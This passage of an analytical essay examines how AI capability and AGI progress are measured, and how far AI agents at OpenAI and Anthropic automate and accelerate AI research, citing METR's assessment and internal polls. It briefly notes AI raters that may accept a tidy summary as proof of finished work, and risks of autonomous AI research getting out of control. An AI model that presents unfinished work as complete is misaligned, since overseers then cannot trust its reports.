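| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Hearing contributed 6 of those points, as many as mathematics, because GPT-4 couldn't process sound at all. The equal weights treat learning to transcribe speech as the same increase in power as learning calculus, which is a matter of opinion.

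The score also gives no credit for ability beyond that of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Astra's success with research problems can't add any points. Speed has ten parts worth one point each, and both models got full credit for reading, writing and arithmetic. Being a thousand times faster at those would not have made up for their zeros in reaction time and moving a mouse. The cap suits a test of whether a machine has all the abilities of a person, but it makes the score a poor measure of power, since an ability far beyond any human's may matter more than anything else about a system. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that the score is a good measure of power, and they note that AI able to engineer a pandemic or run a major cyberattack could come before or after AGI.

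The definition is a list of tasks with examples, which people grade by hand using the best tests they have. This makes the scale harder to game than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues ask graders to watch for "contortions", where a model uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories can read a huge document every time it starts work, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web.

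### What an average hides

A model's composite score depends heavily on how we combine its scores in different areas. In a hypothetical comparison, Model A is excellent at everything except retaining what it learns, and Model B is mediocre at everything.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 100 | 65 |
| Reasoning | 90 | 65 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 60 |
| Memory storage | 0 | 50 |
| Average, equal weights | 70 | 60 |
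| Average, memory 40% and the rest 20% each | 56 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 50 |

Model A leads by ten points if the four areas count equally. Model B leads if memory counts for more than 37.5 percent of the score, and it leads by a wide margin if each system is scored by its worst area. Model A is the better choice for answering a single hard question, while Model B may be better for a job that depends on remembering lessons from earlier in the week.

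Each rule implies how well one ability can substitute for another. Economists would describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues used for code and human effort. An ordinary average implies an infinite elasticity, so gains in mathematics can always offset losses in memory at a fixed rate. Taking the lowest score implies an elasticity of zero. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, implies an elasticity of 1. The right figure depends on the job, and for many jobs nobody has measured it.

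Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with an average of 90 percent but a zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. But stricter rules can hide progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so the lowest-score rule and the geometric mean each give both models a total of zero, despite the large improvement between them.

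### Abilities that last

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights and to testing a system only once. He borrows the idea of a homeostatic property cluster from the philosophy of biology. Members of a species share many traits, and mechanisms such as interbreeding keep those traits together, although the species has no sharp boundary. Reynolds thinks general intelligence is similar, a set of abilities plus whatever keeps them working together under strain. A model that scores 70 percent for reasoning today and 30 percent in a fresh session tomorrow lacks whatever would keep its abilities working together.

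His proposed weights don't fix the problem he raises. He says a system with no lasting memory shouldn't get a high score, and he calls memory storage an "upstream" ability that makes cumulative learning possible. Yet his illustrative weights, which rely on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, lower storage from 10 percent to 7, below the 8 percent for hearing. With these weights, GPT-5's overall score would rise from 57 to about 64 percent, while its memory score stayed at zero.

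The trouble probably comes from using human correlations. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so the results show how having a somewhat better memory correlates with other abilities, but very little about a mind that can't form memories at all. Reynolds acknowledges that the correlations aren't evidence of cause, and he hopes that later experiments that weaken or strengthen one of an AI's abilities at a time will supply better weights. Meanwhile, he suggests reporting the equal-weight score next to a range, so that readers can see how much the choice of weights matters.

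The proposal for repeated testing is better. Reynolds describes three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Profile stability compares a system's strengths and weaknesses before and after testers change the conditions, for example by rewording questions or taking away tools.
- Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that a system still knows after one, three and seven days, in a clean session with no notes.
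- Error decay is how far mistakes fall over five attempts with minimal feedback, with a penalty for getting worse along the way.

The composite score is the geometric mean of the component scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.54, where an ordinary average would give 0.67. A system that forgot everything would get about 0.01, even with the small floor added to keep the product from reaching zero.

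Reynolds calculates profile stability by taking the correlation between the two profiles, which runs from −1 to 1, adding 1 and halving the result. This is flawed because a randomly scrambled profile, with a correlation of 0, scores 0.5, which he describes as only halfway to random. Stability also stays perfect if every score falls by half, because the pattern of strengths is the same, so he has testers report the change in the average level too.

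Deciding how testers should treat tools is harder. Reynolds describes a system whose recall drops from 80 to 70 percent when testers damage its database, and to 65 percent when they remove it. Another system drops from 80 to 45 and then 20 percent when it loses its long context. He counts the first as a real ability with help and the second as a contortion, and he would score both with little or no help. That is reasonable for learning what a mind is like, but it can mislead as a measure of power, because people use the system with its tools. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that kept its earlier reasoning, and a customer who has that software gets the benefit. That customer cares how often the support breaks and how bad the result is when it does. Reynolds's figures are illustrative, so they don't show how real models would behave. But he does make a testable prediction that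 models with nearly equal totals and stability scores 0.2 or more apart should differ noticeably in real use within six months.

### Numeric gates between levels

A scale can set a minimum score in each area, so that a high score in one can't make up for a low score in another. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) does this for levels from AAI-0 (fixed scripts) to AAI-4 ("full AGI"). Its name refers to the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they could use. The scale rates systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory, use of tools, coordination with other agents and work done per dollar. To reach AAI-3, which Chojecki calls "baby AGI", a system needs at least 0.5 for generality and 0.7 each for planning, memory and tools. AAI-4 requires at least 0.9 for generality and planning, 0.85 for memory and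 0.8 for tools. An evaluator checks the levels from the top down and assigns the first one whose conditions the system meets in full.

Anyone can apply such rules, which is an advantage over "most" and "majority", but their exactness depends on the axis scores. Chojecki converts a raw result to the 0-to-1 scale with two anchors, a baseline scored as 0 and a target scored as 1. Suppose a system solves 60 percent of the planning tasks. With anchors at 20 and 80 percent, its score is 0.67 and it fails the AAI-3 gate of 0.7. If the evaluators had set the target at 75 percent, the score would be 0.73 and it would pass. Chojecki wants evaluators to publish the anchors and hold them fixed for a period. This prevents unannounced changes, but it doesn't justify choosing 75 over 80 percent as the target, or 0.7 over 0.65 as the gate.

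The ladder also has a composite index, a weighted geometric mean of the axes, which is zero if the score on any axis is zero. One axis measures how much a system improves itself, and systems at AAI-0 and AAI-1 score 0 on it by definition. The index is therefore zero for both a script that copies figures between spreadsheets and a capable language model that plans and uses several tools. A reader would have to look at the separate axes to tell them apart.

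AAI-4 also requires a system's rate of improvement to stay above a fixed minimum. Chojecki defines this rate as the gain in the index per unit of resources the system uses. But the index can't exceed 1, so a system at 0.95 has only 0.05 left to gain and must eventually fall below the minimum, however good it is. Chojecki recognizes that the scale compresses progress near its ceiling and offers a stretched version for studying acceleration, but the gates still use the original rate.

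Chojecki's tests over time are more convincing than his thresholds. To reach AAI-2, a system must keep at least 80 percent of its index score for seven days, without human repairs, while websites and software libraries change around it. To reach AAI-3, it must find and install a new tool, improve as a result, and lose the improvement when testers take the tool away. These tests resemble Reynolds's retests but let the system use its usual equipment. Chojecki illustrates the levels with synthetic experiments, so it is not yet known whether real systems would reach them in order.

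### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many published benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead of weights chosen by hand. If one pupil gets 80 percent on one exam and another gets 60 percent on a different one, an examiner can't compare them without knowing which exam was harder. But if enough other pupils took both exams, the examiner can estimate the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the pupils together.

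In the index, the score we expect from a model of ability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the expected scores fit the published ones as closely as possible. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should get 50 percent.

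On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, models with abilities of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 should score 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88 percent. Ten points of ability add 23 percentage points in the middle of the range and 15 near the top, and a model already at 99 percent can gain at most one more. This is why Epoch AI needs harder benchmarks as models improve, and why the links between old and new ones matter. If model P gets 50 percent on an easy test where Q gets 88, and Q gets 12 percent on a hard test where R gets 50, then with slopes of 0.1 Q is 20 points above P and R is 20 above Q. This puts R 40 points above P although the two never took the same test, and an error in either link carries over to the total.

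The best score has risen by a similar amount, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. o1 reached 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. The best score rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and nearly 25 in the next 21, about one and a half times as fast.

The ratio of two scores doesn't measure how much more capable one model is than another, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is in degrees Celsius. Astra's score of 167 is a third higher than GPT-4's 125.8, but adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would cut that lead to 18 percent without changing any expected benchmark score. The size of a point is also arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences are meaningful within the statistical model, because on any one benchmark a 20-point gain shifts the log-odds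 of success by twice as much as a 10-point gain. That doesn't establish that the larger gain adds twice as much useful ability, a problem critics also raised about the vertical axis of time-horizon charts.

The choice of benchmarks still gives some abilities more weight than others. If most of the benchmarks test mathematics and programming, the index mainly reflects those two. The formula also gives each model a single ability, so it predicts that the model with the higher score will do better on every benchmark. When one model is better at proofs and another at office work, at least one of those results counts as noise. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which METR has used. A different set of benchmarks could give a different trend for the same models.

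Compared with the levels and the percentage, the index has no ceiling and doesn't depend on a choice of human group, so it is better suited to tracking the pace of progress once models are past human level at many things. But the score alone doesn't show what work a model can do. An employer who knows that Astra is 17 points above GPT-5 can't tell whether Astra could do the firm's accounts, and would learn more from a much cruder test based on last year's invoices.

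## How much AI automates and speeds up AI research

Most uses of AI don't affect how fast AI improves. A model that drafts contracts may save a law firm half its time, but the next model doesn't arrive any sooner. A model that helps build its successor can make it arrive sooner, and the successor may then do the same for the model after it. Suppose each new generation used to take 12 months and AI cuts that to 10. Five generations then take 50 months instead of 60. If each generation also cuts the time needed for the next one by a tenth, the five take about 41 months.

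In July 2026 METR presented a paper that models whether this feedback could become strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating by itself. Public benchmarks can't answer this question, because they measure what a model can do, not how much AI helped build it. Anthropic concluded that finding this out requires direct evidence from inside AI companies, and several large sets of such evidence became public in the second half of 2026.

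### Share, uplift and acceleration

At a hypothetical AI company, AI does a quarter of the research tasks by itself, so the share of work automated is 25 percent. Researchers get twice as much done as they would without AI, so the uplift is 2. The company's models gain 14 points a year on a capability index, up from 10 in an earlier period. The acceleration factor is the current rate of progress divided by the earlier rate, or 1.4. None of these measures determines the others, although people describe all three as AI speeding up research.

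Uplift can be large even when the automated share is zero. If an assistant halves the time every task takes but a person still carries out each one, the uplift is 2. A company's progress may therefore be accelerating even if its automated share is low. Anthropic's February risk report argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) criticised this argument for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

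Uplift and acceleration also have different baselines. Uplift compares researchers today with the same researchers without AI. Acceleration compares this year with an earlier year, when researchers may already have had some help from AI. If uplift has risen from 1.25 to 2.5 since the earlier year, researchers now do 2.5 times as much as they would without AI, but twice as much as they did in that year.

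Progress does not necessarily speed up in proportion to research effort, because experiments also need computing power and, once researchers have used the easy ideas, each gain takes more work than the last. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of research effort, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.41 times as fast.

### The share of research that AI leads

Measuring how much of AI research AI does requires a list of the tasks involved. According to *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, Epoch AI has proposed a list of more than 60 tasks, partly to keep people from mistaking the automation of single steps for the replacement of a researcher. For example, an agent may fix an error in an experiment's code without having helped choose the research question.

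In September 2026, OpenAI used Epoch AI's framework to sort its agents' activity into six phases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists these as choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Agent use grew across the phases of research between January and August, but agents rarely did high-level planning.

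Epoch AI's automation levels grade how much of a task AI does, from AL0, where it has no part, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL4, AI does most of the task and a person supervises. People who look only at results can easily mistake AL4 for AL5. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in the six months before its September report needed at least one human intervention. A log of finished tasks would list these as successes, although the agents would have failed at some of them without supervision.

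Anthropic's index measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" (AL4 work). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put the share at under 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. None of the tasks it measured ran with full autonomy.

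Such a share depends on how much weight each task gets. The table shows a hypothetical researcher who works 40 hours a week and has handed most of the coding to AI.

| Task | Hours before AI | Hours now | Does AI lead it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 16 | 4 | Yes |
| Running experiments | 8 | 10 | No |
| Analysing results | 10 | 14 | No |
| Choosing what to try | 6 | 12 | No |

AI leads one task in four, so the automated share is 25 percent if every task counts equally. It is 40 percent if we weight tasks by the hours they took before AI, and 10 percent if we weight them by the hours people spend on them now. Pre-AI hours are better for estimating how much time AI saves. Current hours are better for seeing what people still have to do, but with these weights the automated share falls as AI improves at coding, because researchers spend less time coding.

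Anthropic used its own models to assign the levels. These may share the blind spots of the models whose work they rate, for example by accepting a tidy summary as evidence that the work is finished. The February figure limits how much this could have inflated the result. If the rater had wrongly rated even 5 percent of tasks as AL4, Anthropic would have reported a share of about 5 percent in February, but it reported less than 1 percent. A constant bias in favour of AI therefore can't explain the rise, though a change of rater could, as could a growing number of tasks that look finished when they aren't.

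Part of the suddenness comes from the cut-off at AL4. Suppose a company has 100 equally weighted tasks, one at AL4 and 99 at AL3. If a better model moves 25 of the AL3 tasks up one level and leaves the rest unchanged, the share that AI leads jumps from 1 to 26 percent. If the 99 tasks had risen from AL1 to AL3 the year before, the index would have stayed near zero. Publishing the share of work at every level would show both changes.

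The low starting point also makes the index hard to extrapolate. A straight line through the two figures reaches 51 percent in February 2027 and 100 percent a year later. If the share instead started at 1 percent and the odds that Claude leads a task keep growing by the same factor every six months, it reaches 92 percent by February 2027. Starting from half a percent would make the growth steeper still. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. That is a reasonable guess, but two measurements six months apart can't rule out a much faster or slower path.

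### How much the agents can do at OpenAI

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, estimated how often agents finish real research tasks on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

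Results vary widely between kinds of work, which these averages don't show. The table combines results from OpenAI's study with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are particular tasks, so the rows may overlap.

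| Kind of work | Agents succeed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents are more than twice as reliable at monitoring a training run as at starting one. A company that automates monitoring still needs someone who can launch runs, and that person's time may limit how many runs the company can start.

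OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the improvement may not come from better models. Suppose agents succeed at 50 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of difficult ones. If the share of routine tasks rose from a third to nine tenths, the overall success rate would rise from 23 to 46 percent with no change in the agents. It would take a shift that large to explain the whole rise, and there is some evidence that the mix shifted toward harder tasks instead. Help Net Security reports that, according to OpenAI's September data, researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks as the year went on, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

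Use grew much faster than the success rates. By October, researchers were each running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per calendar day on average, 11 times as much as in May. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, up from $1,500 in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. By comparison, the software firm that He and colleagues studied spent $856 per developer in a month.

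These are inputs, and more agent time doesn't establish that research is going faster. OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its supply of computing power had grown over the same period, so agents can't account for the whole increase. Experiments are also only an intermediate product of research. Researchers complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that they have to check closely before they scale it up, and of agents that lack judgment about research.

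People still supplied most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the study, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

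### From preferences to uplift

None of those figures measures uplift, because none compares researchers with and without AI. OpenAI came closer by asking 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power.

We can turn the first answer into a rough estimate of uplift. If a team of ten would give up at most four people to keep its agents, then six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, and the uplift is 10/6, or about 1.67. This assumes that output is proportional to headcount. If output instead grows with the square root of headcount, perhaps because the team shares a fixed amount of computing power, six people produce 77 percent as much as ten, so the agents have less to make up and the implied uplift is 1.29. The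 same calculations for computing power give 1.43 and 1.20.

People may answer such questions badly because they wouldn't actually lose their colleagues. Over only three months, losing a colleague who trains others or plans next year's work may also seem to matter little. But a trade makes people compare AI with something they value, which is better than asking how many times faster they feel.

Infobae describes another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024. The choice ignored cost. At list prices, $2,400 a day of model use would pay for more than three engineers at the $15,000 a month assumed in earlier examples. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, and its engineers probably earn more than that, so it is unclear which option gives more for the money.

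The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats uplift minus 1 as the quantity that grows. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only what AI adds. A rise from 1.1 to 1.2 increases a researcher's output by 9 percent but doubles AI's contribution, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the contribution then doubles every six months, uplift goes from 1.2 to 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2 over two years. Output rises by 17 percent in the first six months and by 62 percent in the last six, so someone tracking only the uplift ratio might look for a breakthrough to explain the acceleration, even though AI's contribution doubled at a steady rate.

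Subtracting 1 makes the measure very sensitive to errors when uplift is small. METR's second trial with developers gave uplifts of 1.22 for returning participants and 1.04 for new ones. The first figure is only 17 percent higher than the second, but AI's contribution is more than five times as large, at 0.22 compared with 0.04. In METR's first trial, developers took longer with AI, so the contribution was −0.16, which would stay negative however many times it doubled. The measure is more useful when uplift is well above 1, as it now seems to be at AI companies.

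### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the acceleration factor comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff examined internal data on how Anthropic trains its models and how much computing power this uses. They also read the company's analyses and forecasts, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

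METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the company was making about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. The index's arbitrary zero doesn't affect this comparison, because it cancels out when we subtract scores to get a rate.

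The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index. From all the evidence it looked at, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's staff disagreed about the figure, though most of those on the project believed it was about two.

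Some of the speed-up would be hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and no change in the rate before or after it. Three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October, made that argument much harder to defend. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

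METR was confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more of it every year, but it had also done so in the earlier period. Steady growth in compute helps produce steady progress, so compute could have sped up progress only if it had started growing faster.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of that 0.9 increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's part had grown since. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous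 work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop further progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, computing power or data. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed, but it warns that readers have to rely on its judgment far more than they should on a question this important. Even seeing the evidence might not settle the question, since METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to combine it.

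Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If he is right that it could speed up other companies, publishing the evidence would increase the risk that the assessment is meant to measure. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's profits, which makes his position awkward for a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

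Anthropic's August risk report shows why outside access matters even when it changes the estimated speed-up only slightly. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

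A reader of the public version could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3. METR said the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

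### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in informal Slack polls, where users of the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives 12 as the average, while Infobae describes it as the most that employees claimed. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

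Even if every answer was accurate, a company's research could speed up much less than its people's work. A ten-week research cycle, for example, might consist of five weeks of people's work and five weeks of waiting for experiments and training runs to finish. If AI makes people 12 times as fast, their part takes less than half a week, but the cycle still takes 5.4 weeks. The company then completes cycles 1.85 times as fast, which is close to METR's figure for progress. By Amdahl's law, it could never complete them more than twice as fast without shortening the wait.

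Suppose employees exaggerate and are really only three times as fast. Their part takes 1.7 weeks, the whole cycle takes 6.7 weeks, and the company speeds up by a factor of 1.5. A fourfold error in employees' estimates of their own speed therefore changes the company's speedup by less than a quarter. This makes it hard to check the polls against the company's progress, and just as hard to predict progress from the polls.

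In practice, the polls probably do exaggerate the speedup. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A few enthusiasts can also dominate an average. If nine people report a factor of 3 and one reports 93, the mean is 12. Some respondents may also have counted extra work they would never have done by hand. METR's review of staff surveys at Anthropic in May found problems with sample size, the framing of questions and coarse answer options.

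The polls and the index also make different comparisons. Employees compared their work in October 2026 with what it would have been at that time without AI. METR compared the company's progress with a period that ended in October 2025, when staff already had useful coding tools. Both figures could be right even if none of the research time went to waiting. If AI had already doubled researchers' productivity in the earlier period, they would now be doing six times as much as they did then, and if the easy ideas were running out, six times the work might bring only twice the progress.

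### Whether progress has really doubled

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, and one of the main reasons it lists is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the first period in the comparison, may have been unusually slow. Any error in the score at the point where the two periods meet also changes both rates, in opposite directions. Suppose the best score rose 16 points in the 19 months to October 2025 and 19 points in the next 12 months. The yearly rates are then about 10 and 19 points, an acceleration by a factor of 1.9. But if Anthropic had an unreleased model in October 2025 that scored 3 points higher than any in the data, the real gains were 19 points and then 16. The yearly rates become 12 and 16, and the factor falls to about 1.3.

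OpenAI's results don't show the same doubling as Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's own estimate for the best models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. If the two scales match, OpenAI has been only about 17 percent faster than that trend, though the periods overlap, which would hide some of the acceleration. Part of Anthropic's doubling may have come from catching up with competitors, which can't continue once a company is in front.

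Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. When Epoch AI found faster progress on three of its four measures in April, it credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed that method, and a new method can speed up progress for a while even without help from AI. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025. It also means that the 80 percent credited to AI a year later depends heavily on interviews and on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

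The index mostly contains tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so progress on work that is harder to judge may not have accelerated at all. If half of the abilities that matter are improving at 1.9 times the old rate and the other half at the old rate, the average is 1.45 times the old rate. METR's tests give some support to this concern, since its staff found no use for any of the AI evaluations that models had designed. But METR also saw evidence that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects and that some growth rates had risen again recently, so correcting for all of these factors might raise the estimate.

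Naam objects for a different reason: he saw no sign of METR's rapid growth in the results on OpenAI's own research tasks, which he read as flat. He put the 80 percent time horizon on those tasks at 16 minutes. OpenAI's later results, from November, allow a rough test. We can treat tasks in the two bands as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the bands' geometric midpoints, and draw a logistic curve like METR's through the two success rates for each month.

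| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At a 50 percent success rate, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, or one doubling every five months. This is slightly slower than other recent estimates for METR's tasks, which are about four months. At 80 percent, the horizon barely changed, and the October figure happens to match Naam's. The tasks in OpenAI's data take at least two hours, so an estimate for 15-minute tasks is a long extrapolation. A change in what researchers delegate could also distort both rows.

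Naam's reading is therefore wrong for tasks of several hours, where agents clearly succeed more often than they did in March. It may still hold for reliability. On the October curve, an agent working without help would complete only 21 percent of tasks that take a person two eight-hour days. OpenAI's "research intern" can be useful for work of that length because people direct it, but the time they spend directing it reduces any uplift it gives them.

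## Which effects appear at which level

In the graded view of AI power, different effects on the world appear at different levels of ability, and predicting each one often requires a different measure. For example, an agent that can monitor a training run but usually fails to launch one will change some jobs at an AI company long before others. The table lists four effects for which there is some evidence.

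| Effect | Relevant measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer networks | How many steps of an attack AI can link together | AI completed a 32-step simulated attack in 2026 |
| Help for novices with dangerous biology | How often novices succeed in the laboratory with and without AI | A trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI | Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in these jobs is 19 percent below that of their peers, for disputed reasons |
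| Faster AI progress | Acceleration factor | About 2 at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |

The network attack is a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Passing it shows that a model can complete a long attack, but the test doesn't measure how the model would do against a company whose staff notice the intrusion and respond.

The biology trial could have missed a substantial effect. Suppose 5 percent of novices can finish a laboratory task without AI and 10 percent can with it. If half of the 153 participants used AI, we would expect about four successes without it and eight with it, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

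The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who reported the employment gap in August 2026, found no widespread displacement of workers. Companies may be giving AI the routine work they used to give beginners. But higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hurt beginners in fields such as software, and economists disagree about how much of the gap each cause explains. Any effect of AI on beginners' jobs depends on how widely companies use it as well as on what it can do.

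These results don't establish the order in which the effects appear, because the biology trial used older models than the ones that can complete the network attack. They do show that a single yes-or-no answer to whether today's systems are AGI is of little use, because it can't reflect how the evidence differs across the four rows of the table.

### Following specific capabilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that policy should depend on three capabilities instead of an unspecified threshold for AGI. The three are highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The paper's reason is that AI's abilities are uneven. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the "r"s in "strawberry". AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes, and it could threaten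 national security while still failing a definition of AGI because it can't drive a car.

The three capabilities also call for different responses. If a model has expert knowledge of viruses, its developer can check users' identities and give full access only to people with a legitimate need, such as virologists. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would permanently make these checks useless. With autonomous AI research, one country's attempt to race ahead could alarm its rivals or get out of control. To prevent this, the paper relies mainly on deterrence, with each country able to sabotage the other's project.

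As one metric, the paper proposes testing whether amateurs in a controlled setting can create powerful biological or cyber weapons. This is better than asking whether a model has "expert-level" knowledge, since a model may answer an expert's questions and still be unable to help a novice complete the laboratory work.

The argument is strongest for weapons, where the harm depends on a few identifiable skills. It is weaker for AI research, because waiting for "fully autonomous" research would miss the acceleration that comes from partial automation. Hendrycks and colleagues still use a general threshold, "superintelligence", for systems vastly more capable than people at virtually all tasks. "Virtually all" is as vague here as in definitions of AGI, although "vastly" should leave fewer borderline cases.

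### Superhuman and automated coders

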